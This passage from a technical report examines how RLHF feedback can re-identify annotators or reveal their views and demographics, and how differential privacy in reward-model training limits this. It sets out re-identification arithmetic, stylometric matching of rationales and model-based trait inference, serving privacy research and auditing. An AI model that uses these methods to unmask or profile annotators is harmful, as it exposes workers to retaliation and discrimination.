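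Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit halves the number of candidates. Singling out one of 20,000 annotators takes

$$\log_2 20{,}000 \approx 14.3 \text{ bits.}$$

A choice on which annotators split evenly provides one bit, so the attacker needs at least 15 of them. If annotators split 90 to 10, a choice provides on average

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.47 \text{ bits,}$$

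and the attacker needs about 31. The average conceals a large difference between siding with the majority and dissenting.

| Known choice | Bits from each | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 1 | 15 |
| 90–10 split, on average | 0.47 | 31 |
| 90–10 split, chose with the 90% | 0.15 | 94 |
| 90–10 split, chose with the 10% | 3.32 | 5 |

Five opinions that few others share identify an annotator about as well as 94 popular ones. Ratings of rare films helped more to identify people in the Netflix attack for the same reason.

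Fifteen is a minimum, because after 15 evenly split choices the attacker should still expect $20{,}000/2^{15}\approx0.6$ other annotators to match by chance. Reducing this to 0.01 takes 21 choices, and a bound by Narayanan and Shmatikov gives the same result for these numbers.

The calculation assumes that the choices are independent, but real ones often aren't. Someone who prefers short answers will prefer them on many prompts, so the attacker learns less from each new choice. The labels within a single item also overlap. In PrivacyAlign, by Tamber and colleagues, the interface warned annotators when they preferred the only response they had marked as leaking sensitive information, which encouraged them to make their preferences and labels agree.

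It also assumes that people answer consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often have no settled opinion and form one on the spot. In data they examined, excluding the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency matters to an attacker who has answers from another occasion, but not to one who saw the recorded choices. If an annotator would repeat an evenly split choice only four times in five, each earlier answer provides 0.28 bits, and the minimum rises from 15 choices to 52.

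### Why overlap matters

The largest simplification is that every annotator judged the same prompts. In practice, a dataset may contain thousands of prompts, with a few people judging each one. An attacker who knows an annotator's choices from another project usually knows her answers to different prompts, so can't compare them with the dataset.

Lermen and colleagues measured this effect with film discussions on Reddit. They split the posts of 9,781 people into two profiles each, one from the main film community and one from smaller ones, then tried to match the profiles using only the films discussed. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of people whose profiles shared one film and 48.1% of those whose profiles shared ten or more. Nearly half of the users had only one shared film. The study excluded people whose profiles shared no films, since no method based on film preferences could match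 them. Annotators who work on two unrelated projects would usually have no such overlap either.

Identification is easier, though, for someone who knows which prompts an annotator saw, because few annotators judged the same prompts. PrivacyAlign had 599 annotators, so singling one out takes about 9.2 bits of information. Each annotator judged six samples. If every choice split the annotators evenly, knowing all six of one person's choices would provide six bits and leave about nine candidates. But only two to six people judged each training prompt, so a colleague who remembers one prompt that an annotator complained about can narrow the 599 candidates to at most six, without knowing what the annotator chose.

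A demographic profile can also identify someone. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on data from 2,614 annotators to predict how each would label texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety. The model had the kind of prediction head that reward models use. Adding each annotator's age, gender, race and education improved predictions somewhat, and adding an ID code improved them much more. When the code was included, demographics added almost nothing.

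Most of the gain from demographics came from annotators whose combination of the four traits was unique. Demographics gave no consistent gain for people with common profiles, and neither traits nor codes helped for annotators absent from training. The model had learned how particular people label, and used a rare combination as a substitute for their ID. Deleting the ID column but keeping the demographic columns would therefore leave these people's items linked. An auditor can check for this by counting the annotators whose combination of traits no one else shares.

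### Writing habits that carry over between prompts

Rationales let an attacker get around the overlap problem, because a writing habit can show on any prompt. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied four annotators who had each labelled the same pairs of sentences and explained their labels. One wrote longer explanations than the others, and another used more first-person words and words such as "might".

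Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of the four annotators had written an explanation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, while simple features of style gave 50.2% accuracy from a single explanation. Numerical representations of the text's meaning did worse at first, because explanations of the same pair of sentences resemble one another whoever writes them. Accuracy rose to 56.5% after they removed the part of each representation that corresponded to the sentences.

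Averaging the representations of several explanations by the same person cancels much of what is specific to each pair of sentences and keeps what the writer repeats. Accuracy reached 96.4% with groups of 50 explanations.

These groups overlapped heavily because they came from only 250 test items, and the experiment had only four candidates. The result still shows that an attacker with a short list, such as the members of one vendor's team, could probably work out who wrote a set of 50 rationales by comparing them with samples of each person's writing. But picking one person out of four takes two bits of information, compared with 14.3 for one out of 20,000, so the experiment doesn't show that style alone could identify someone in a large workforce.

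### Reading views from feedback

If an annotator repeatedly prefers responses that argue for tighter immigration rules, a reader can guess at her politics without a statistical attack, but the guess may be wrong. She may have preferred those responses because they were better written, or because the instructions rewarded balance and the alternatives were one-sided. If Ghafouri and colleagues are right, she may not have had an opinion before the question came up.

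A person's choices reveal more about their views when taken together. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a person's past ratings and write a short description of the values behind them. Another model then used only this description to predict how the same person had rated other items. The descriptions written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept over 70% of the useful information in the ratings, measured by the improvement over predictions made without information about the rater. This held on all four of the study's large datasets, which covered survey opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements.

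This method works without names or overlap between raters. Anyone with one annotator's items and access to a chatbot could produce a description of that annotator's values in a minute. An auditor might do so innocently, by asking a model to explain why one annotator's attribution scores are so unusual, and would then have a written account of an employee's values.

### Guessing demographic traits

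Guessing a trait takes an extra step, because the attacker has to know how people with that trait tend to choose. In the usual method, which *RAID* (2025) describes, the attacker collects data from people who have disclosed the trait, trains a classifier on that data, and applies it to everyone else. Earlier researchers used this method to predict gender from film ratings. *From Beats to Breaches* (2026) recounts a well-known study in which researchers predicted sexual orientation and political leaning from Facebook Likes alone.

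The closest test on annotators is in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, 2024). It examined whether a model could predict each annotator's traits from their survey answers rather than their labels. Each annotator had rated 20 comments for toxicity. The survey asked which kinds of sites they used, whether they had seen toxic comments, and whether they thought technology improved people's lives.

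| Trait | Accuracy from survey answers | Always guessing the most common group |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 63% | 52% |
| Political stance | 48% | 40% |
| Importance of religion | 37% | 31% |
| Education | 57% | 52% |
| LGBT status | 38% | 81% |

Except for LGBT status, the gains are between 5 and 11 percentage points. The paper also gives 47% for race, against 9% for the most common group, but the 9% can't be right unless the data had at least 12 racial categories. For LGBT status, the model was wrong about most people, so an employer who relied on it would usually act on a false belief. Jaggi and colleagues nevertheless warn that answers to innocuous survey questions can reveal demographics. A feedback record that omits gender but keeps survey answers still contains a clue to gender.

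Evidence from the labels themselves is weaker. Jaggi and colleagues also trained an embedding, or numerical vector, for each annotator to help predict ratings. The embeddings weren't linearly separable by demographic group, meaning that no simple boundary divided the groups.

In *You Are What You Annotate* (2023), Deng, Zhang and colleagues represented each annotator by the average of the vectors for the labels that person had given. Annotators of tweets about Black Lives Matter, elections and Covid-19 formed a spectrum. That dataset has only two labels, and any average of two vectors lies on the line between them, so a spectrum would appear whatever the annotators believed. A person's position on it shows only how often they used each label. Deng and colleagues suggest that the spectrum may reflect political beliefs, but the dataset has no demographic information that could test this.

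On a sentiment dataset with five labels, the same method grouped annotators into five clusters in which different demographics were common. This is better evidence of a connection, but Deng and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye and didn't test whether a new person's cluster predicts their traits.

Traits are easier to infer from longer text. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 consenting people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed every message that a language model had flagged as stating the writer's demographics, then asked Llama-3.3-70B to infer those demographics from the rest. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket, where 1 is perfect. Most of the signal for country and gender was in the first 5% of a history.

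The errors followed stereotypes. The model assumed that people who asked technical questions were men and that people who wrote fluent English were American. It classified half of the women as men and correctly identified nobody aged 45 or over. Annotators who write prompts usually produce much less text than this, so inferences about them should be less accurate. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that models can reliably identify political alignment even from discussions that aren't explicitly political, so politics may be easier to infer than people expect.

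### Do weak group differences protect individuals?

Several studies have found that demographics explain little about how people label. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, trained a model on 111,780 toxicity judgements by 5,002 annotators, with a separate output layer for each person. Adding layers shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve its predictions. Layers shared by random groups of the same sizes worked just as well. Sorensen and colleagues found that demographics added little, except in an opinion survey where political affiliation was highly predictive.

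*Whose Preferences?* (2024), by contrast, found that age, politics and education had statistically significant effects on annotators' judgements of fairness. Both findings can be true, because a real difference between two groups' averages may be too small to help predict one member's judgements.

Labels can reveal a demographic trait even when the trait barely affects each choice, because an attacker can combine many choices. A single choice reveals little in that case, since it gives only as much information about the trait as the trait gives about the choice. Suppose that members of one group pick the more cautious response 55% of the time and members of another, equally large group pick it 45% of the time. An attacker who sees one choice can guess the group correctly 55% of the time. If everyone follows their group's rate independently on each prompt, accuracy rises to 67% after 19 choices,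 the median in PRISM, and to 79% after 67, the median in Community Alignment. It would be almost perfect with the 1,470 choices of an average HH-RLHF annotator.

But the studies above suggest that individuals within each group differ a great deal, and that these differences persist. If individual rates vary around the group average with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an attacker who knew someone's rate exactly would still guess their group correctly only about 63% of the time. Observing more of that person's choices would give a more precise estimate of their rate but hardly any more information about their group.

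The findings on demographics suggest that annotators' ordinary choices are a poor guide to their gender or age, mainly because each person has their own habits. But those habits are what an attacker needs to recognise the same person in two datasets.

The protection is weakest on prompts about the groups themselves. Earlier work that Orlikowski and colleagues cite found, for example, that LGBTQ annotators tend to rate homophobic content as more toxic than other annotators do. An attacker who can select such prompts needs far fewer prompts to infer an annotator's group, and an attribution tool that answers queries by topic would let the attacker select them.

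### Running the tests on people who agreed to it

An auditor can't measure whether feedback can be tied to a person, a view or a demographic trait without knowing the right answers, and trying to identify unsuspecting annotators would cause the harm that the audit is meant to prevent. The tests therefore need either annotators who have agreed to take part or invented ones.

To test whether feedback can be linked to the same person, the auditor can recruit consenting annotators and divide each person's items between two new codes. A tester then tries to match the halves without needing names, and may abstain. Lermen and colleagues did this with the Reddit histories of 5,000 people, with a one-year gap between the halves and 5,000 unrelated profiles added as distractors. Their pipeline matched about a third of the users at 99% precision, using hundreds of comments per user. In an annotation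 test, the two halves should cover different prompts if the expected attacker is from another project, and some of the same prompts if the expected attacker is a colleague.

Testing whether a rationale leads to a name requires text about real people who can be found on the web, but the text can be synthetic, so no annotator has to be exposed. Wen and Li started with 822 people who had revealed their identities in question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. A language model used facts from those pages to write an interview for each person, and reviewers removed direct identifiers. Human judges who tried to distinguish 50 of these interviews from 50 real ones were right 49.3% of the time. The five best attackers named the right person in 47% to 48% of the 822 cases. An auditor could generate rationales and prompts in the same way. The resulting identification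 rate would overstate the risk to a typical annotator, because these people have an unusually large public presence, but comparing rates across redaction methods can show which works best.

An overall success rate can understate how accurate an attacker's confident guesses are. For the six strongest attackers with web search, 18% to 45% of all the names they proposed were right, compared with 89% to 97% of the names marked as high confidence. An auditor should report the accuracy of high-confidence guesses along with the number of wrong names, since a false match harms someone who may have had nothing to do with the dataset.

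The auditor's tools need testing too. When Wen and Li instructed models not to identify anyone, the average rate of successful identification fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already retrieved it, so the name would have been in the logs. Turning off web search only partly helps, because three open-weight models named 15% to 28% of the 822 people from memory.

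To test whether feedback reveals demographic traits, the auditor needs annotators who have reported their traits and consented to the test. The auditor should train the classifier on some of these people and test it on others. If the same person appears in both groups, the classifier can succeed by recognising her, as the models in *Beyond Demographics* did. The classifier should also beat two baselines, one that always guesses the most common group and one that guesses from the assigned prompts without the annotators' choices. The second is needed because a vendor that sends Urdu prompts to Urdu speakers reveals their language before they make any choices. People who agree to the test may be less concerned about privacy than those who refuse, so the results could miss the annotators whom exposure would harm most.

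Each test should then run on three versions of the same attribution output: items without codes, items grouped by annotator, and a ranking of the most influential items. Grouping lets the attacker combine weak clues, as it did when accuracy rose from under 60% to 96.4% for the four writers. Ranking tends to show the attacker unexpected choices, because they usually have the largest scores. If a table shows the five highest-scoring items under each code, and only a tenth of annotators made each of those choices, it provides 16.6 bits about each person. Singling out one annotator in 20,000 takes 14.3 bits. Five random items with the same 90–10 split would provide 2.3 bits on average.

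## Training the reward model under differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any attack, including one not yet invented, can reveal about a single record in a reward model's training data. A failed attack doesn't provide the same assurance, because the attack may just be weak. To train a model with DP, the developer adds enough random noise during training that changing one record would barely change the probability of producing any particular model.

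Write $M(D)$ for the model that a noisy training procedure $M$ produces from dataset $D$, and let $D'$ be a dataset that differs from $D$ in one record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set $O$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta$$

The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ sets the limit, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. The parameter $\delta$ is roughly the probability that the limit fails, and researchers often set it to about one in 100,000.

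Suppose $O$ contains the models that would make an attacker conclude that a particular record was in the training data. Then the left side is the attack's detection rate, and the probability on the right is its false alarm rate. At $\varepsilon=1$, an attack with a 1% false alarm rate can detect the record at most 2.7% of the time. At $\varepsilon=8$, the factor $e^\varepsilon$ is about 3,000, so the guarantee allows an attack with the same false alarm rate to detect the record almost every time.

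Anything a developer computes from a privately trained model without going back to the data keeps the model's privacy guarantee. Using the data again weakens the guarantee, and in the simplest accounting the $\varepsilon$ values add up. A developer who trains a new reward model on the same feedback every month at $\varepsilon=1$ reaches a total of $\varepsilon=12$ after a year. Computing attribution scores also uses the data again, because it requires the gradient of each feedback item, so training a reward model privately doesn't make an attribution report about it private.

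### Label, item or annotator

The guarantee depends on what counts as one record, so the developer has to decide that first.

| Protected unit | How neighbouring datasets differ | What the guarantee doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Label | One choice is reversed | The prompt, the responses, and the fact that the item was used |
| Item | One whole feedback item changes | The combined effect of the annotator's other items |
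| Annotator | All of one person's items change | Facts that other people's data reveal anyway |

Jiang and colleagues argue for protecting only the label. In the Reddit summary data, for example, the post is public and a language model wrote the summaries, so the annotator's choice is the only personal part. Adding noise to hide the text too would make the model worse for no benefit.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, protect the whole item rather than only the label, because they are concerned about the people who write prompts. Their example is a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who asks about treatment for early-onset Parkinson's disease. They agree that protecting the label suits annotators who only choose between responses. Label protection would not be enough for PRISM's participants, who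 wrote their own prompts.

Protecting the labels doesn't hide participation. An employer may still be able to find out whether a particular comparison was in the training data, even if the model reveals nothing about which response the annotator chose.

### Flipping some of the labels

Randomized response, a survey technique from 1965, protects a choice by sometimes reversing it. Software keeps the annotator's choice with probability

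$$\alpha=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and otherwise records the opposite. At $\varepsilon=1$ it keeps the true choice with probability 0.73. Anyone who reads the record learns something about what the annotator preferred, but she can always say that the software flipped her answer.

The flips follow a known rule, so an analyst can correct for them in aggregate. If a share $p$ of annotators prefer Response 1, the expected share in the noisy records is

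$$q=\alpha p+(1-\alpha)(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q-(1-\alpha)}{2\alpha-1}$$

At $\varepsilon=1$, the denominator is 0.46, and dividing by it makes any random error in $q$ about 2.16 times as large. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so estimating a near-even preference equally well takes $2.16^2\approx4.7$ times as many labels. A preference that splits 80 to 20 takes 6.8 times as many.

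| $\varepsilon$ | True choice kept | Labels needed for a near-even preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 400 times as many |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 16.7 times |
| 1 | 73.1% | 4.7 times |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.7 times |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.1 times |

A reward model that treats the noisy labels as true learns preferences that are too weak. In the ten-comparison model, where eight annotators picked the longer response, the expected share of labels favoring the longer response falls from 80% to 64% after noise is added. The weight on length would then be about 0.57 instead of 1.39.

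Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, which later work builds on, correct this bias with a different loss:

$$L=-\alpha\log P(\text{recorded choice})+(1-\alpha)\log P(\text{other choice})$$

Averaging over the possible flips cancels the terms for the response the annotator rejected and leaves $2\alpha-1$ times the ordinary loss on her true choice. With enough data, the minimum is therefore where it would be without the flips. The correction would not help much with ten comparisons, because the flips alone give the corrected share a standard error of 30 percentage points. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error falls to about one point.

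Chowdhury and colleagues also compare two places to add the noise. In the local model, software randomly flips some labels before the developer sees them. In the central model, the developer has the true labels and adds noise during training. The extra error from privacy shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ in the local model and $1/n$ in the central one, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Collecting 100 times as many comparisons therefore reduces this error tenfold in the local model and a hundredfold in the central one. In simulations on synthetic data with up to 10,000 comparisons, errors were also larger in the local model. But the central model requires annotators to trust the developer with their real choices.

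In *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) tested local differential privacy on real preference data. They flipped labels in 38,821 training comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B. They then used PPO to train a language model on the reward model's scores, with the usual KL penalty for drift.

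| Model | Win rate on test comparisons | Clean labels that would carry as much information |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.8% | |
| Private, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 53.0% | About 97 |
| Private, $\varepsilon=0.5$ | 55.4% | About 2,300 |
| Private, $\varepsilon=2$ | 60.7% | About 22,500 |
| Non-private DPO | 70.4% | 38,821 |

The last column multiplies the number of labels by $(2\alpha-1)^2$, a formula from Wu and colleagues. This explains why training at $\varepsilon=0.1$ achieved nothing, but not why the model at $\varepsilon=2$ is still ten points behind, since 22,500 labels is a lot. Some of that gap probably comes from comparing PPO with DPO. The comparison doesn't include a run of their own method without noise, which would have separated the effect of the noise from that of the algorithm.

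In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) trained a model to reproduce how people in different countries answer opinion questions. Its similarity to the human answers, where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.686 before training to 0.843 after training without noise. With randomized response, it rose to 0.748 at $\varepsilon=1$ and 0.836 at $\varepsilon=5$.

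In another experiment, using data from the World Values Survey, randomized response did as well as non-private training at $\varepsilon=16$. This is weak evidence for the method, because Qi and colleagues calculate that even $\varepsilon=9$, which adds more noise, would change fewer than one of the 1,500 training labels. They also reworded each survey question 20 times and added noise to every copy separately. An attacker who recovered the noisy labels could compare the 20 copies, so the effective $\varepsilon$ for the underlying answer is up to 20 times the stated value.

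Jiang and colleagues' method, PrivDPO, multiplies each item's loss by a random factor instead of flipping labels, which biases DPO. The factor keeps the average gradient correct, and the noise acts only along the direction in which the gradient depends on the annotator's choice. They used the method on models with up to 32 billion parameters. It may also work for reward models, which share the Bradley-Terry loss with DPO.

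### Adding noise to the gradients

Protecting a whole item takes a different method, since software can't flip a prompt. The standard one is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which changes each step of training:

1. Draw a random batch $B$ of items and compute each item's gradient $g_i$.
2. Shorten any gradient longer than a fixed length $C$ to that length. This is called clipping, and it limits the sensitivity, the most that one item can change the total.
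3. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise in proportion to $C$.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights with the result:

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{|B|}\Big(\sum_{i\in B} g_i\min\big(1,\tfrac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\big)+\sigma C z\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the noise level, and $z$ is a list of independent random numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, one for each weight. A program called a privacy accountant calculates the privacy budget $\varepsilon$ for the whole run from $\sigma$, the batch size and the number of steps. Developers usually choose $\varepsilon$ first and use the program to find the matching $\sigma$.

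Every weight gets its own noise, so the total noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. With a batch of 1,000 items, $\sigma=1$ and 2,048 weights, the noise is about 5% as long as the longest possible average gradient. With the 42 million LoRA weights that Min and colleagues trained, it is about 6.5 times as long. Much of that noise probably falls in directions that hardly affect the scores, but its size is still a strong reason to train few weights.

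Cho and Sun freeze Google's Gemma-2B-IT and train only a linear scoring layer on top of it, applying DP to this step alone. A public language model then writes several responses, and the reward model picks the best one. This uses no additional privacy budget because it doesn't use the feedback data. If the developer had also fine-tuned the language model on the annotators' preferred responses, the reward model's privacy guarantee would not cover leaks from the language model.

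The experiment used 40,000 comparisons sampled from HH-RLHF, with 32,000 for training and the other 8,000 for testing. Each figure is the percentage of test comparisons in which the method ranked the response the annotator chose above the other one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | $\varepsilon=0.5$ | $\varepsilon=1$ | $\varepsilon=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
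| Private DPO | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Private reward model, then private policy training | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

The advantage over the other two methods may be somewhat overstated, because those methods ranked responses by total log-probability, which tends to favour short ones.

Cho and Sun don't report a non-private figure, so the table can't show how much accuracy privacy cost. Their theory suggests that it cost little. For a reward model with $d$ weights and $n$ items, the bound on the error has two parts:

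$$\frac{d}{n}+\frac{d}{n^2\varepsilon^2}$$

The second part is due to privacy. With 32,000 items and $\varepsilon=0.5$, it is 8,000 times smaller than the first, ignoring constants and logarithms. Accuracy also rose by less than one point when the privacy budget quadrupled, which is consistent with the frozen features being the main limit. But an accuracy just under 60% is poor for a reward model. To improve it, the developer would have to train more weights, and the noise would then reduce accuracy more.

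*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* compares DP-SGD with non-private training, and the loss in win rate varies widely. For Pythia-2.8B fine-tuned on HH-RLHF, the win rate fell from 38.7% without noise to 37.0% with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon=2$. For Llama-3-8B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of about 14,000 comparisons, it fell from 59.1% to 45.8% at $\varepsilon=4$. Even with this larger drop, the AUC of a PREMIA-style membership test fell only from 0.70 to 0.62.

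The paper's own method lost much less. It compresses each comparison to 20 numbers, groups similar comparisons into clusters, and trains a small private reward model on each cluster. These reward models then rank new responses to public prompts, and the language model trains only on the results. On HH-RLHF the win rate was 56.5% at $\varepsilon=2$ and 57.5% without noise. The win rates are higher partly because a stronger language model wrote the responses, but the one-point difference is further evidence that small reward models can tolerate the noise.

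### When one annotator supplies 500 items

Suppose an annotator contributed 500 items to a reward model trained with item-level differential privacy (DP) at $\varepsilon=1$. Replacing one item can change the probability of any set of models by a factor of at most $e$. These factors multiply, so replacing all 500 items can change it by a factor of up to $e^{500}$, or about $10^{217}$. The annotator's guarantee is therefore $\varepsilon=500$, which provides no meaningful protection. The actual leak may be far smaller, but DP no longer ensures that it is.

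Randomized response can't protect an annotator who contributes 500 labels without removing almost all the information from those labels. To guarantee $\varepsilon=1$ for the person, each label gets $\varepsilon=1/500$, and the software keeps the true choice with probability 0.5005. At that setting, the million labels from 2,000 such annotators together carry as much information as one clean label.

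Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that this gets worse as annotators do more work. If the number of annotators stays the same, the error bound for randomized response grows with the square root of the number of labels per person. Their alternative, AUP-RLHF, protects all of one annotator's labels together, but not the prompts or responses. At each training step it works as follows:

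1. It averages the gradients of each annotator's items, so that each person counts once.
2. It checks whether most of these averages are close to one another, and stops training if they are not.
3. It removes annotators whose averages are far from most of the others.
4. It averages the rest and adds noise in proportion to how closely they agree.

An average over many items varies less between people than a single item does, so the noise can be smaller than with ordinary clipping.

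Zhang and colleagues tested AUP-RLHF on Reddit summaries, with 1,800 users and 50 comparisons each. At $\varepsilon=3$, every private method tested produced a language model that lost to the starting model more often than it won. At $\varepsilon=8$, AUP-RLHF won 63% of the time with Gemma 2 2B, up from 39% at $\varepsilon=3$. So it became useful only at a privacy budget where the formal guarantee is weak. The identical number of comparisons per user suggests that the researchers divided up the data themselves. Real annotators would probably agree less, which would hurt AUP-RLHF because it depends on agreement.

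More data solves the problem only if it comes from more people. With the total number of comparisons fixed, increasing the number per person from 5 to 50 raised the noise in AUP-RLHF from 0.14 to 0.46 at $\varepsilon=3$. HH-RLHF would be particularly hard because it has only 115 annotators, each supplying almost 1% of the average.

A developer who plans ahead can limit how many items each person contributes. Each PrivacyAlign annotator judged six, so item-level protection at $\varepsilon=0.5$ would guarantee $\varepsilon=3$ for each person. Deleting the annotator IDs is no substitute, because a person's items affect the model together whether or not anyone can link them. Qi and colleagues argue that removing respondents' identities narrows the practical gap between protecting one answer and protecting one person, but an attacker may still be able to link a person's items through writing habits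 or a rare demographic profile.

### What private training leaves exposed

DP limits what the model reveals, but the developer still has the raw data. Under central DP, that includes every true choice, along with rationales, time stamps and annotator IDs. Someone who stole the database, or a curious employee with access to it, could read all of this, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Local randomized response protects the choices if nobody stores the originals, but then the developer can't check an individual annotator's work against the true labels. It also doesn't protect rationales, so one that says "Response 2 is much safer" reveals the annotator's true choice even if the software flipped it.

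DP also doesn't hide facts about a group. Suppose a reward model shows that annotators from a small religious community dislike a certain kind of answer. Anyone who knows that a particular annotator belongs to the community can then guess her view. DP limits only what her own participation adds, and this guess would be just as good if she had never taken part.

Qi and colleagues demonstrated a leak of this kind. They trained a language model on the average survey answers of different regions, and an attacker with access to the model could often tell which region a set of answers came from. They didn't use DP, but noise just large enough to hide one respondent would barely change a region's average, so it probably wouldn't stop the attack.

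### Whether the noise silences minorities

If only one annotator holds a view, DP has to hide it, because her data must not noticeably change the model. The definition of DP doesn't require larger minorities to lose their influence too. At $\varepsilon=1$ per person, a group of 100 annotators may change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to $e^{100}$. The loss of influence that critics worry about comes from the methods developers use to satisfy the definition.

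Clipping can bias the reward model toward the majority preference even without noise. In the ten-comparison model, the gradients balance when the model predicts the longer response with probability 80%. At that point, the eight agreeing comparisons each contribute a gradient of 0.2, and the two dissenting comparisons each contribute 0.8 in the opposite direction. If the developer clips gradients at 0.5, the two dissenting comparisons can contribute only 1.0 in total. The gradients then balance at 87.5%, where the eight agreeing comparisons each contribute 0.125, so the model overestimates how much people agree. Raising the clipping length to 0.8 removes this bias but requires more noise.

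Research on classifiers has found similar effects. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) shows mathematically that DP-SGD clips groups with larger gradients more severely, and that underrepresented groups have higher error. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) reports that smaller groups often lose accuracy in practice. Its method reduces this loss by setting a minimum clipping length when the training procedure adjusts the length automatically. Choosing settings specifically for private training may also help. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) describes earlier work that concluded the disparity arises mainly when developers reuse settings chosen for non-private training.

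Another possible remedy is to model each group separately, but noise then affects small groups more because they have less data. In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), separate models generally reduced disparities between groups, but under strong privacy they disadvantaged the minority when group sizes were unequal. In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, private reward models gave better results with several clusters than with one, but the method discards clusters with too few comparisons. AUP-RLHF drops individual annotators whose average gradient is far from those of more than half the batch, so an annotator who consistently disagrees with the majority could be left out of most training steps.

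Randomized response treats everyone's labels alike, and with the corrected loss it doesn't favour the majority, but the extra uncertainty affects small groups more. At $\varepsilon=1$, the standard error for a near-even preference rises from 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points for a group with 10,000 labels, and from 5 to 11 points for a group with 100. A developer could easily mistake a real difference in the smaller group for noise.

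Nobody seems to have measured how private training changes a reward model's accuracy for different groups of annotators. A developer could do so by training the model with and without DP, using several random seeds for each, and comparing accuracy on held-out items from each group. With only 100 items per group, the margin of error on each group's accuracy is about ten percentage points, so the test could easily miss a five-point drop.

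## How much attribution accuracy survives differential privacy

An attribution score estimates how much one feedback item changed a reward model. Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any one item can change the model, so stronger protection leaves less influence to measure. Panda and colleagues measure influence by how well someone could tell apart models trained with and without an item, which is the same quantity that DP limits. Their measure applies to one item in one dataset, and its sign shows whether the item made a behaviour more or less likely. The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ limits influence in either direction for every possible item in every possible dataset, so most items' influence is far below that limit.

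### The most that one record can change

Suppose a developer trains a reward model many times with DP noise, and some behaviour, such as scoring a flattering answer above a correct one, appears in a share $p$ of the runs. Without a certain record, it would appear in a share $q$. The record is whatever the guarantee protects, either one item or all of one annotator's items. With $\delta=0$, DP limits both the probability of the behaviour and the probability of its absence:

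$$p\le e^{\varepsilon}q, \qquad 1-q\le e^{\varepsilon}(1-p)$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $1+(p-q)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,[1-(p-q)]$, and therefore

$$p-q\;\le\;\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

The same cap holds with $p$ and $q$ swapped, and a nonzero $\delta$ raises it by at most $\delta$. No tighter cap is possible from $\varepsilon$ alone, because randomized response reaches this one. At $\varepsilon=1$, randomized response records an annotator's true choice with probability 0.73 and the opposite with probability 0.27, a difference of 0.46.

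| $\varepsilon$ | Largest change in a behaviour's probability | Highest probability one record could give a behaviour that otherwise has 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 55% |

The cap also applies to the average of any measure between 0 and 1, such as accuracy. *Data value estimation on private gradients* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a looser cap for such measures, $e^{\varepsilon}-1+\delta$, which is already above 1 at $\varepsilon=1$ and so places no limit on them. Neither cap covers the raw gap between two reward scores, because that gap has no fixed range.

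At $\varepsilon=0.1$, an auditor can trace almost nothing to one record. A behaviour that appears in half of training runs with the record would appear in at least 45% of runs without it. Confirming a five-point difference at two standard errors would take about 800 models retrained with the record and 800 without. At $\varepsilon=1$, about eight of each would be enough to confirm the largest effect that differential privacy allows.

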